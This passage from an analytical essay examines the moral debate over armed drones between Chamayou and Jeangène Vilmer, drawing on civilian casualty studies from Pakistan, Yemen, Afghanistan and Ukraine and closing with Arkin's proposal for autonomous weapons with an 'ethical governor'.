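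Other drone strikes won't replace a deadlier attack. Voeten (2012), in *Is the Marginal Cost of a Drone Strike Too Low?*, complained that both sides in the *New York Times* debate had missed this. The critics didn't say what drone strikes replaced, while the defenders, Plaw and Strawser among them, relied heavily on comparisons with deadlier methods. Voeten argued that when killing becomes cheaper, less important targets get onto the list. In the example, suppose the commander would send the jet in only half of such cases if he had no drone. Giving him drone B, which he uses every time, then raises average civilian deaths per case from 0.50 to 0.60. The drone spares civilians only if he would otherwise have sent the jet in more than 60% of cases.

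Jeangène Vilmer calls it "very optimistic and historically ignorant" to think that the United States might have left Pakistan alone. He expects that without drones it would have used missiles and bombs, as it had before. Even if the Americans had stayed away, he argues, the Pakistani military would have done more of the fighting. By his figures, its air force flew more than 5,500 sorties over the north-western tribal areas between the end of 2008 and the end of 2010, dropping 10,600 bombs on 4,600 targets. Its ground offensive in the Swat valley, from April to July 2009, killed nearly 2,000 people and displaced 3.4 million. *For Now, Drones Are the Best Option* (Fair 2012) also describes Pakistani operations as the deadlier alternative. Jeangène Vilmer repeated the argument to Libération in 2017, calling armed drones a lesser evil that is preferable to the alternatives, not to "peace".

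These figures show that Pakistani operations were terrible for civilians, but not that American drones prevented any such operations. The bombing and the Swat offensive took place while the drone campaign was growing, and Jeangène Vilmer himself says that Pakistani operations complemented the American ones. Pakistan might have bombed more if the United States had struck less, but his argument needs evidence for that beyond these totals.

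Chamayou also neglects the victims of not striking, since targets who are spared may go on to kill. Jeangène Vilmer complains that the book almost makes the terrorists disappear, and mentions the September 2013 attack on a church in Peshawar that killed 81 people. Chamayou is right to include "no strike" among the options, but he has to count its consequences, just as Jeangène Vilmer has to show that the alternative to drones really was more bombing.

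This counts against what Strawser and Plaw told newspaper readers, who wanted to know whether the strikes in Pakistan should continue. It doesn't refute "Moral Predators", whose argument applies only to attacks that are already justified.

### Rules for killing well

Chamayou thinks the language of this debate does damage whichever side wins. Philosophers and lawyers write about killing in a dry, bureaucratic style that makes it seem unreal. He asks what "collateral damage" looks like and whose bodies the phrase refers to. He also describes a trick with the burden of proof. Once people accept that the drone is the more ethical weapon in principle, critics have to prove with figures that it isn't in practice. If they succeed, defenders can blame misuse or human error instead of the weapon.

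Chamayou is also wary of critics who demand transparency. Their requests for exact casualty figures and the procedures behind each strike leave the argument to statisticians and forensic doctors. He contrasts this with Madiha Tahir's interview with Sadaullah Wazir, a teenager from North Waziristan who lost both legs and an eye in a strike in September 2009. News reports said the strike had probably killed an al-Qaeda commander, but it had not. Tahir writes that people like Sadaullah want the killing to stop; they don't ask for "transparency and accountability." According to Geographical Imaginations, Sadaullah later died without receiving even an apology.

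This is moving, and it's a fair warning to anyone who thinks that publishing the rules makes the strikes acceptable. But Chamayou himself relies on transparency when, in the same chapter, he uses what *New York Times* reporters had learned about how American officials classified the dead. Voeten gives another reason to want transparency, which is that openness and outside checks would make each strike harder to authorise, so there would be fewer of them. Fewer strikes would be a real gain for people living under the drones, even though it falls short of what Tahir's interviewees wanted.

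In a review quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Danse macabre*, Elliott Prasse-Freeman turns a similar complaint against Chamayou, saying that the book takes up the worries of soldiers and commanders and not those of "the brutalized". Sadaullah's testimony is an exception, but much of the book does concern what drones do to courage and military honour, which are unlikely to be the main concerns of people in Waziristan.

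### Philosophers in the service of armies

Jeangène Vilmer's complaint about judging philosophers by their employers also applies to Chamayou's remark that two articles on drones got Strawser his job at a military school. But Chamayou's remark that Strawser found support for his views in an Israeli arms maker's brochure is fairer than Jeangène Vilmer thinks. Strawser needed evidence that drone crews can tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, and a company's praise for its own missile is weak evidence. That weakness would be a bad reason to reject the principle of unnecessary risk, which doesn't depend on what any missile can do.

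Chamayou does not appear to have answered the review. Gregory partly defends him in Geographical Imaginations' *Ideology of the drone* (2013), finding his arguments subtler than Jeangène Vilmer suggests. Gregory also objects that Jeangène Vilmer treats a Kosovo-style air campaign or a cruise missile barrage as the only alternative to drones, although the United States had also sent special forces into Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Jeangène Vilmer (2017) maintained his criticism in a preface to a book on military drones, where he used the term "Chamayou syndrome" for the habit of confusing the drone with the American and Israeli killing campaigns.

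Chamayou's remarks about jobs and brochures rest on a serious claim, that moral philosophy helps armies to kill. "What use is moral philosophy?" he asks, and answers that one of its uses is to wage war. He has good evidence for this in Israel's case. Kasher and Yadlin developed their principles with a team at a military college, and by their own account the final document went to the chief of staff and to generals involved in fighting terror. When the newspaper *Haaretz* asked officers about the hundreds of Palestinian civilians killed in the Gaza offensive, nearly all replied that massive force had protected their soldiers. Kasher has boasted that what Israel does "is becoming the law".

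The American evidence is much thinner. Strawser said the Naval Postgraduate School hired him because it wanted a voice in the debate about drones, but this shows only what the school hoped for. The strikes in Pakistan had been going on for six years when "Moral Predators" appeared, and Chamayou names no official who ordered or defended one because of it. Philosophers might still help a government by making the public more comfortable with the strikes, and this seems to be what he mostly has in mind. But his chapters on necroethics contain no evidence that their arguments changed what people thought.

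## Does the precision of drones spare civilians?

Strawser's duty to use drones no longer holds if they are worse for civilians than the aircraft they replace. Defenders usually answer that drones are precise. Leon Panetta, who ran the CIA under Obama, called them very precise and very limited in collateral damage, as if the second followed from the first. Chamayou devotes a chapter to arguing that it does not. A missile can land exactly where the crew aimed it and still kill a family in the next room. It can also kill only one man, who turns out to be a shopkeeper. Chamayou therefore distinguishes how close a weapon lands to its aiming point, how wide an area it kills in, and whether the crew aimed at the right person.

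### The missile

Drones are good at hitting the point they are aimed at. By the estimates Gregory gives in Geographical Imaginations, half of all Hellfire missiles land within 9 to 24 feet (about 3 to 7 metres) of it. For bombers in the Second World War, the equivalent distance was at first around 3,000 feet. Strawser and a CIA officer both compared drones favourably with earlier bombing, and the officer mentioned Dresden. Chamayou replies that almost anything looks precise next to Dresden, and that drones should be compared with other present-day ways of doing the same job. Jeangène Vilmer says Chamayou is "absolutely right about that", but they disagree about what those other ways are.

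Chamayou compares drones with soldiers on the ground. By his figures, a Hellfire missile kills everyone within 15 metres and wounds people within 20, while a hand grenade kills within 3 metres, so the missile's lethal area is 25 times as large. Jeangène Vilmer compares the Hellfire with the weapons he expects the United States would otherwise use, the Tomahawk cruise missile and the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb.

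| Weapon | Radius | What the radius measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand grenade | 3 m | Lethal radius | Chamayou |
| Hellfire missile | 15 m | Everyone inside dies | Chamayou |
| Tomahawk missile | about 30 m | Lethal radius | Jeangène Vilmer |
| GBU-12 bomb | about 200 m | Blast radius | Jeangène Vilmer |
| GBU-12 bomb | 61–91 m (200–300 feet) | Half the people inside die | Geographical Imaginations |

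The two figures for the bomb are far apart, and Jeangène Vilmer may have mistaken feet for metres. Gregory warns that such figures are hard to compare because they don't all measure the same thing. But even on Gregory's lower figures, the bomb endangers an area 17 to 37 times as large as the Hellfire's lethal area, so Jeangène Vilmer is right that the missile is less destructive.

However, the table ranks explosives rather than aircraft, so it doesn't show that taking the crew out of an aircraft makes it safer for the people below. A Reaper can carry GBU-12s in place of two of its Hellfires. According to Gulf News, it can also fire a much smaller weapon that kills one person and leaves people in the next room unhurt. The main carrier of the Hellfire is a crewed attack helicopter.

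A grenade's small lethal radius does not show that soldiers would kill fewer civilians than drones would. Gregory cites an estimate by the journalist Gareth Porter that American night raids in Afghanistan killed more than 1,500 civilians in ten months of 2010 and 2011. Chamayou gives the example of the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, where he says the choice was between a drone and commandos. Jeangène Vilmer answers that bombers and Tomahawk missiles were also options. He says the Americans sent commandos to collect documents, confirm the death and remove the body, not to protect the neighbours.

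People can also walk into the lethal area after the crew has fired. Crews choose an empty spot beforehand so that they can steer the missile there if, for instance, children appear. Brandon Bryant, a former sensor operator whose account Gregory quotes, remembered a strike in northern Afghanistan in which a child came round the corner of a building about three seconds before impact, too late to divert the missile. When the crew asked in the mission's chat window whether that had been a child, somebody in a command centre replied that it was a dog.

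### The guillotine and the camera

John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, went further than Panetta and suggested that no weapon had ever allowed the United States to distinguish so effectively between an al-Qaeda terrorist and innocent civilians. Chamayou answers that a guillotine cuts off heads precisely, but its precision doesn't help anyone tell the guilty from the innocent.

Jeangène Vilmer replies that a guillotine does not help identify the guilty, whereas a drone "does produce knowledge." If someone buries a bomb in an Afghan road, the crew of an armed drone can see it and destroy it at once. Without the drone, he says, the bomb goes off, and soldiers may take revenge on a nearby village, as US Marines did at Haditha in Iraq in 2005.

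He is right that the analogy leaves out the camera, but Chamayou goes on to ask what a crew could see on the screen that would identify a fighter. The people the United States hunts with drones don't wear uniforms. Carrying a gun proves little in a place where civilians carry guns too, and Chamayou quotes a Yemeni official who said everyone in Yemen is armed.

The Daikundi attack is a good test of Jeangène Vilmer's reply, because the drone crew had hours to watch the convoy. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) summarises the official inquiry by Major General Timothy McHale. American special forces were operating in the neighbouring province of Uruzgan, and their commander believed that the convoy was carrying insurgents who were trying to outflank him. It was carrying more than 30 civilians, and the attack killed up to 23 of them and injured 12.

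McHale found that the commander had waited several hours before ordering the attack, but that the drone crew had given him inaccurate reports. The crew ignored or downplayed information that the convoy was not an attacking force. Command posts in Afghanistan should have checked the crew's reports but failed to analyse them properly. According to Stars and Stripes, the inquiry also found that someone had seen two children among the vehicles before the strike. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO force, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

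The camera had therefore supplied the information that should have stopped the attack. Jeangène Vilmer could reasonably call this human error, since the crew misread what was on the screen. But video helps a crew only when they interpret it correctly, so if he credits the drone for their correct readings, he must also count their misreadings against it.

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten Afghan civilians after about eight hours of surveillance. The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), based on interviews with 29 people, attributed the mistake partly to confirmation bias: people who already suspected a driver took his ordinary errands as evidence against him. The inspector found no violation of the law. More video would not necessarily have helped, because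 it would also have given the watchers more innocent behaviour to misread.

### Who counts as a combatant

Signature strikes depend on this kind of interpretation, since the crew doesn't know the target's name. Chamayou describes two changes that make them possible. Officials speak of "suspected militants" instead of combatants, a looser category that can include people who merely belong to a group or sympathise with it. They also judge a person by what his habits suggest he probably is, rather than by what he is doing. Chamayou imagines them telling a man that his way of life makes him 70 per cent likely to be a militant, so they have the right to kill him. If they killed a hundred such men, about thirty would not be militants.

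The way officials counted the dead could hide civilian deaths. In June 2011 Brennan said that there had been almost no collateral deaths in the past year. The *New York Times* reporters Jo Becker and Scott Shane later revealed that the administration counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant, unless explicit intelligence proved after his death that he was innocent. If a missile killed four fighters, two farmers and a farmer's wife, officials would count one civilian death instead of three unless such intelligence cleared the farmers. Few people investigate strikes in places that outsiders can hardly reach.

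Chamayou's most ambitious claim is that drones make it impossible to tell combatants from civilians. Under the law of armed conflict, soldiers may attack a civilian only while he takes a direct part in hostilities, which on a battlefield he shows by shooting at them. If one side sends only drones, Chamayou says, there is no battle to take part in and there are no troops to threaten. He compares the drone to a powerful microscope that destroys whatever it is supposed to show, and calls the drone a new kind of indiscriminate weapon.

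Gregory calls this an artful claim that oversimplifies. In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones also watched over ground troops and fired in support of them, so crews could see plenty of combat. He thinks the argument is powerful for Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Even there it goes too far, because a man burying a bomb in a road is visibly taking part in hostilities even if no soldiers are nearby.

The book's opening case doesn't fit the argument either. American and Afghan soldiers were on the ground near the convoy, and their presence made the mistake more likely because their commander was expecting enemy reinforcements. Chamayou has good grounds for saying that a camera often can't show who is a fighter, but he hasn't shown that the absence of combat is the reason.

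### Counting the dead in Pakistan and Yemen

Individual disasters can't show how often drones kill civilians, and the early figures from Pakistan varied widely. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Light on the Accuracy of the CIA's Predator Drone Campaign* (2010) disputed press reports implying that 98 per cent of the dead were civilians. The newspaper *Dawn* had reported that 44 strikes in a year killed five militant leaders and more than 700 innocent people. The Jamestown researchers made their own estimate from Western and Pakistani news stories because, as Duck of Minerva pointed out, nobody was keeping track.

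Avery Plaw studied the question with Matthew Fricker and Brian Glyn Williams before he wrote the newspaper article that Chamayou attacks. In *Practice Makes Perfect?* (2011), they checked American officials' claim that the CIA had sharply reduced civilian deaths against independent databases of strikes. They found significant support for the claim, at least in its more moderate versions, and thought the decline was partly due to deliberate changes in how the CIA chose its targets.

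Casualty databases can miss civilians whom the underlying reports leave out. The news stories about the strike that maimed Sadaullah Wazir mentioned neither him nor the three relatives who died, one of whom used a wheelchair. Anyone who relied on those stories would have recorded no civilian casualties.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London generally published the highest civilian estimates of the three main groups that tracked the strikes. Yet it counted only four civilians (1.3 per cent) among the at least 308 people killed in about 65 strikes in Pakistan from January 2012 to July 2013, according to Opinio Juris' *Do drones cause fewer civilian casualties than traditional combat?* (2013). The Bureau may have missed some civilian deaths, but it would have had to miss a great many for this period to resemble the earlier press reports.

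*Double Standards* (2021) used the Bureau's data to examine why the numbers fell. The Obama administration had adopted a rule requiring officials to be nearly certain that a strike would not harm civilians. The researchers learned from interviews with officials that the rule took effect in Pakistan 18 to 30 months before it was publicly announced. They compared strikes before and after it took effect, assuming that nothing else relevant changed abruptly at the same time, and found a large drop in civilian casualties.

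The result depends on officials having remembered the date correctly, but it is good evidence for Jeangène Vilmer's view that the rules were at fault. It counts against Panetta's argument, because the drones were precise under the looser rules too.

The counts for Yemen are too poor to show whether drone strikes there came to kill fewer civilians. Airwars reported at least 54 strikes before Obama's May 2013 speech announcing the policy, with 49 to 56 civilian deaths, and 23 strikes afterwards, with 7 to 24. The rate was about one civilian death per strike before the speech and between 0.3 and 1 after it, so it may have fallen by two-thirds or not at all. Airwars saw no improvement comparable to the one in Pakistan and suggested that American intelligence in Yemen was worse.

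### Drones and crewed aircraft

A low death toll doesn't show that drones are better than other aircraft. In July 2016 the White House estimated that 473 strikes outside conventional war zones since 2009 had killed between 64 and 116 civilians. Common Dreams (2016) calculated that this was one civilian death for about every seven strikes, although the higher estimate gives one for every four. International air strikes in Afghanistan in 2014 had a lower rate, killing one civilian for every eleven strikes, according to UN figures.

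Micah Zenko and Amelia May Wolf made a much starker comparison the same year, claiming that drone strikes away from battlefields killed 35 times as many civilians as air strikes in conventional wars. Barela and Plaw objected to the data and to the conclusions people drew from it in *The Precision of Drones* (2016). All such comparisons are difficult partly because the strikes have different purposes. An air force at war may bomb a trench or an empty bridge, while a targeted killing often takes place at somebody's house.

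Larry Lewis, an analyst who advised the US military, made a better comparison in 2013 by looking at drones and crewed aircraft in the same war. He studied air attacks in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011 and found that drone strikes were about ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than strikes by crewed aircraft, according to Law in Action's *Civilian Deaths from Drone Strikes*. He published the finding with Sarah Holewinski of the Center for Civilians in Conflict.

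In Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*, Lewis explains that this number refers to how often an attack harmed any civilians. When an attack did harm civilians, the average number of casualties was about the same for both kinds of aircraft. Drones also did not necessarily harm more people in total. Suppose, with invented figures, that drones carried out 60 of 1,000 attacks and that one in ten of these harmed civilians, compared with one in a hundred of the other 940. Drones would then account for 6 attacks that harmed civilians, and crewed aircraft for about 9.

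The study's main weakness is that only its executive summary is public, as Geographical Imaginations notes, so outsiders can't check whether drones were given harder missions, such as attacks in villages. The figures also cover a single year, after commanders had tightened the rules for air attacks. But the study is the closest anyone has come to testing the comparison that Strawser's argument needs, and drones did badly. If the missions were similar, commanders in Afghanistan had no duty under his principle to use drones that year.

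### Ukraine

In Ukraine, both armies now use huge numbers of small drones that have little in common with a Predator. Most are first-person-view drones, which send live video to an operator up to about 30 kilometres away and either drop a small explosive or dive into the target. In UN Geneva's *Short-range drones* (2025), Danielle Bell, who heads the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, makes roughly Jeangène Vilmer's argument that cameras should help operators distinguish civilians from military targets. But she adds that "civilians continue to be killed in alarming numbers."

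*Deadly Drones* (2025) reports that the mission verified 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. The region of Kherson, where the Dnipro river forms the front line, had 1,660 of these casualties, about 55 per cent. Investigators visited the area, interviewed survivors and examined more than 100 Russian drone videos. In some, the drone follows a bus along its usual route and drops a munition through the ventilation window in the roof. The report concludes that better targeting technology made drones more precise but did not make civilians safer.

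There is also a parallel with the American rule about military-age men. About two-thirds of the civilians hit by short-range drones were men, compared with 50 to 55 per cent for other weapons in Kherson. The monitors suggest that operators may assume men are soldiers. In one case, a local official said, Russians killed a 71-year-old man in the street and posted the video, claiming he was a Ukrainian soldier.

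Many attacks on civilians were deliberate. The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine found in *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity targeting civilian population through drone attacks* (2025) that Russian units had intentionally attacked civilians along more than 300 kilometres of the Dnipro. An operator who wants to hit an ambulance is more likely to succeed with a precise weapon.

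The evidence about the Ukrainian side is weaker. The monitors attributed 89 per cent of the casualties they verified to Russian attacks in Ukrainian-controlled territory, but they had no Ukrainian drone footage to examine. The Commission looked into Russian allegations against Ukrainian drone units but could not reach a conclusion because it had no access to the occupied areas and Russia did not answer its questions.

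Short-range drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380 in October 2026, or 19 per cent of all civilian casualties that month, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). In Kherson, casualties from all weapons were lower than in previous months, perhaps partly because of a temporary local ceasefire.

Jeangène Vilmer could rightly call all this misuse. Chamayou's explanation that drones abolish combat doesn't fit this case, because two armies are fighting each other and both have drones. But his simpler point about the guillotine, that precision helps an operator hit whomever he chooses, still applies.

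### Machines that choose their targets

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin makes a similar humanitarian claim for weapons that would select targets themselves. He thinks a robot could behave more humanely in battle than soldiers do because it feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. One program would propose an attack, and another, an "ethical governor", would block it if it broke the laws of war. Chamayou answers that somebody still has to tell the program what counts as a target and how many civilian deaths are acceptable. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American software predicted more than 30 civilian deaths for each of 22 planned air strikes, and General Tommy Franks approved them all. A robot programmed with his threshold would have carried them out. It would also be hard to say who should stand trial for a robot's crime, and a robot can't refuse an order as a soldier can.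 The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reported that short-range drones had killed and injured more civilians in June than in any earlier month of the war. People told the monitors they felt hunted while shopping or walking their dogs. Arkin could reply that a robot programmed to obey the law would have left these people alone. But the Commission found that the units attacking civilians along the Dnipro were under a centralised command, and a commander who wants to kill civilians can keep the ethical governor off.
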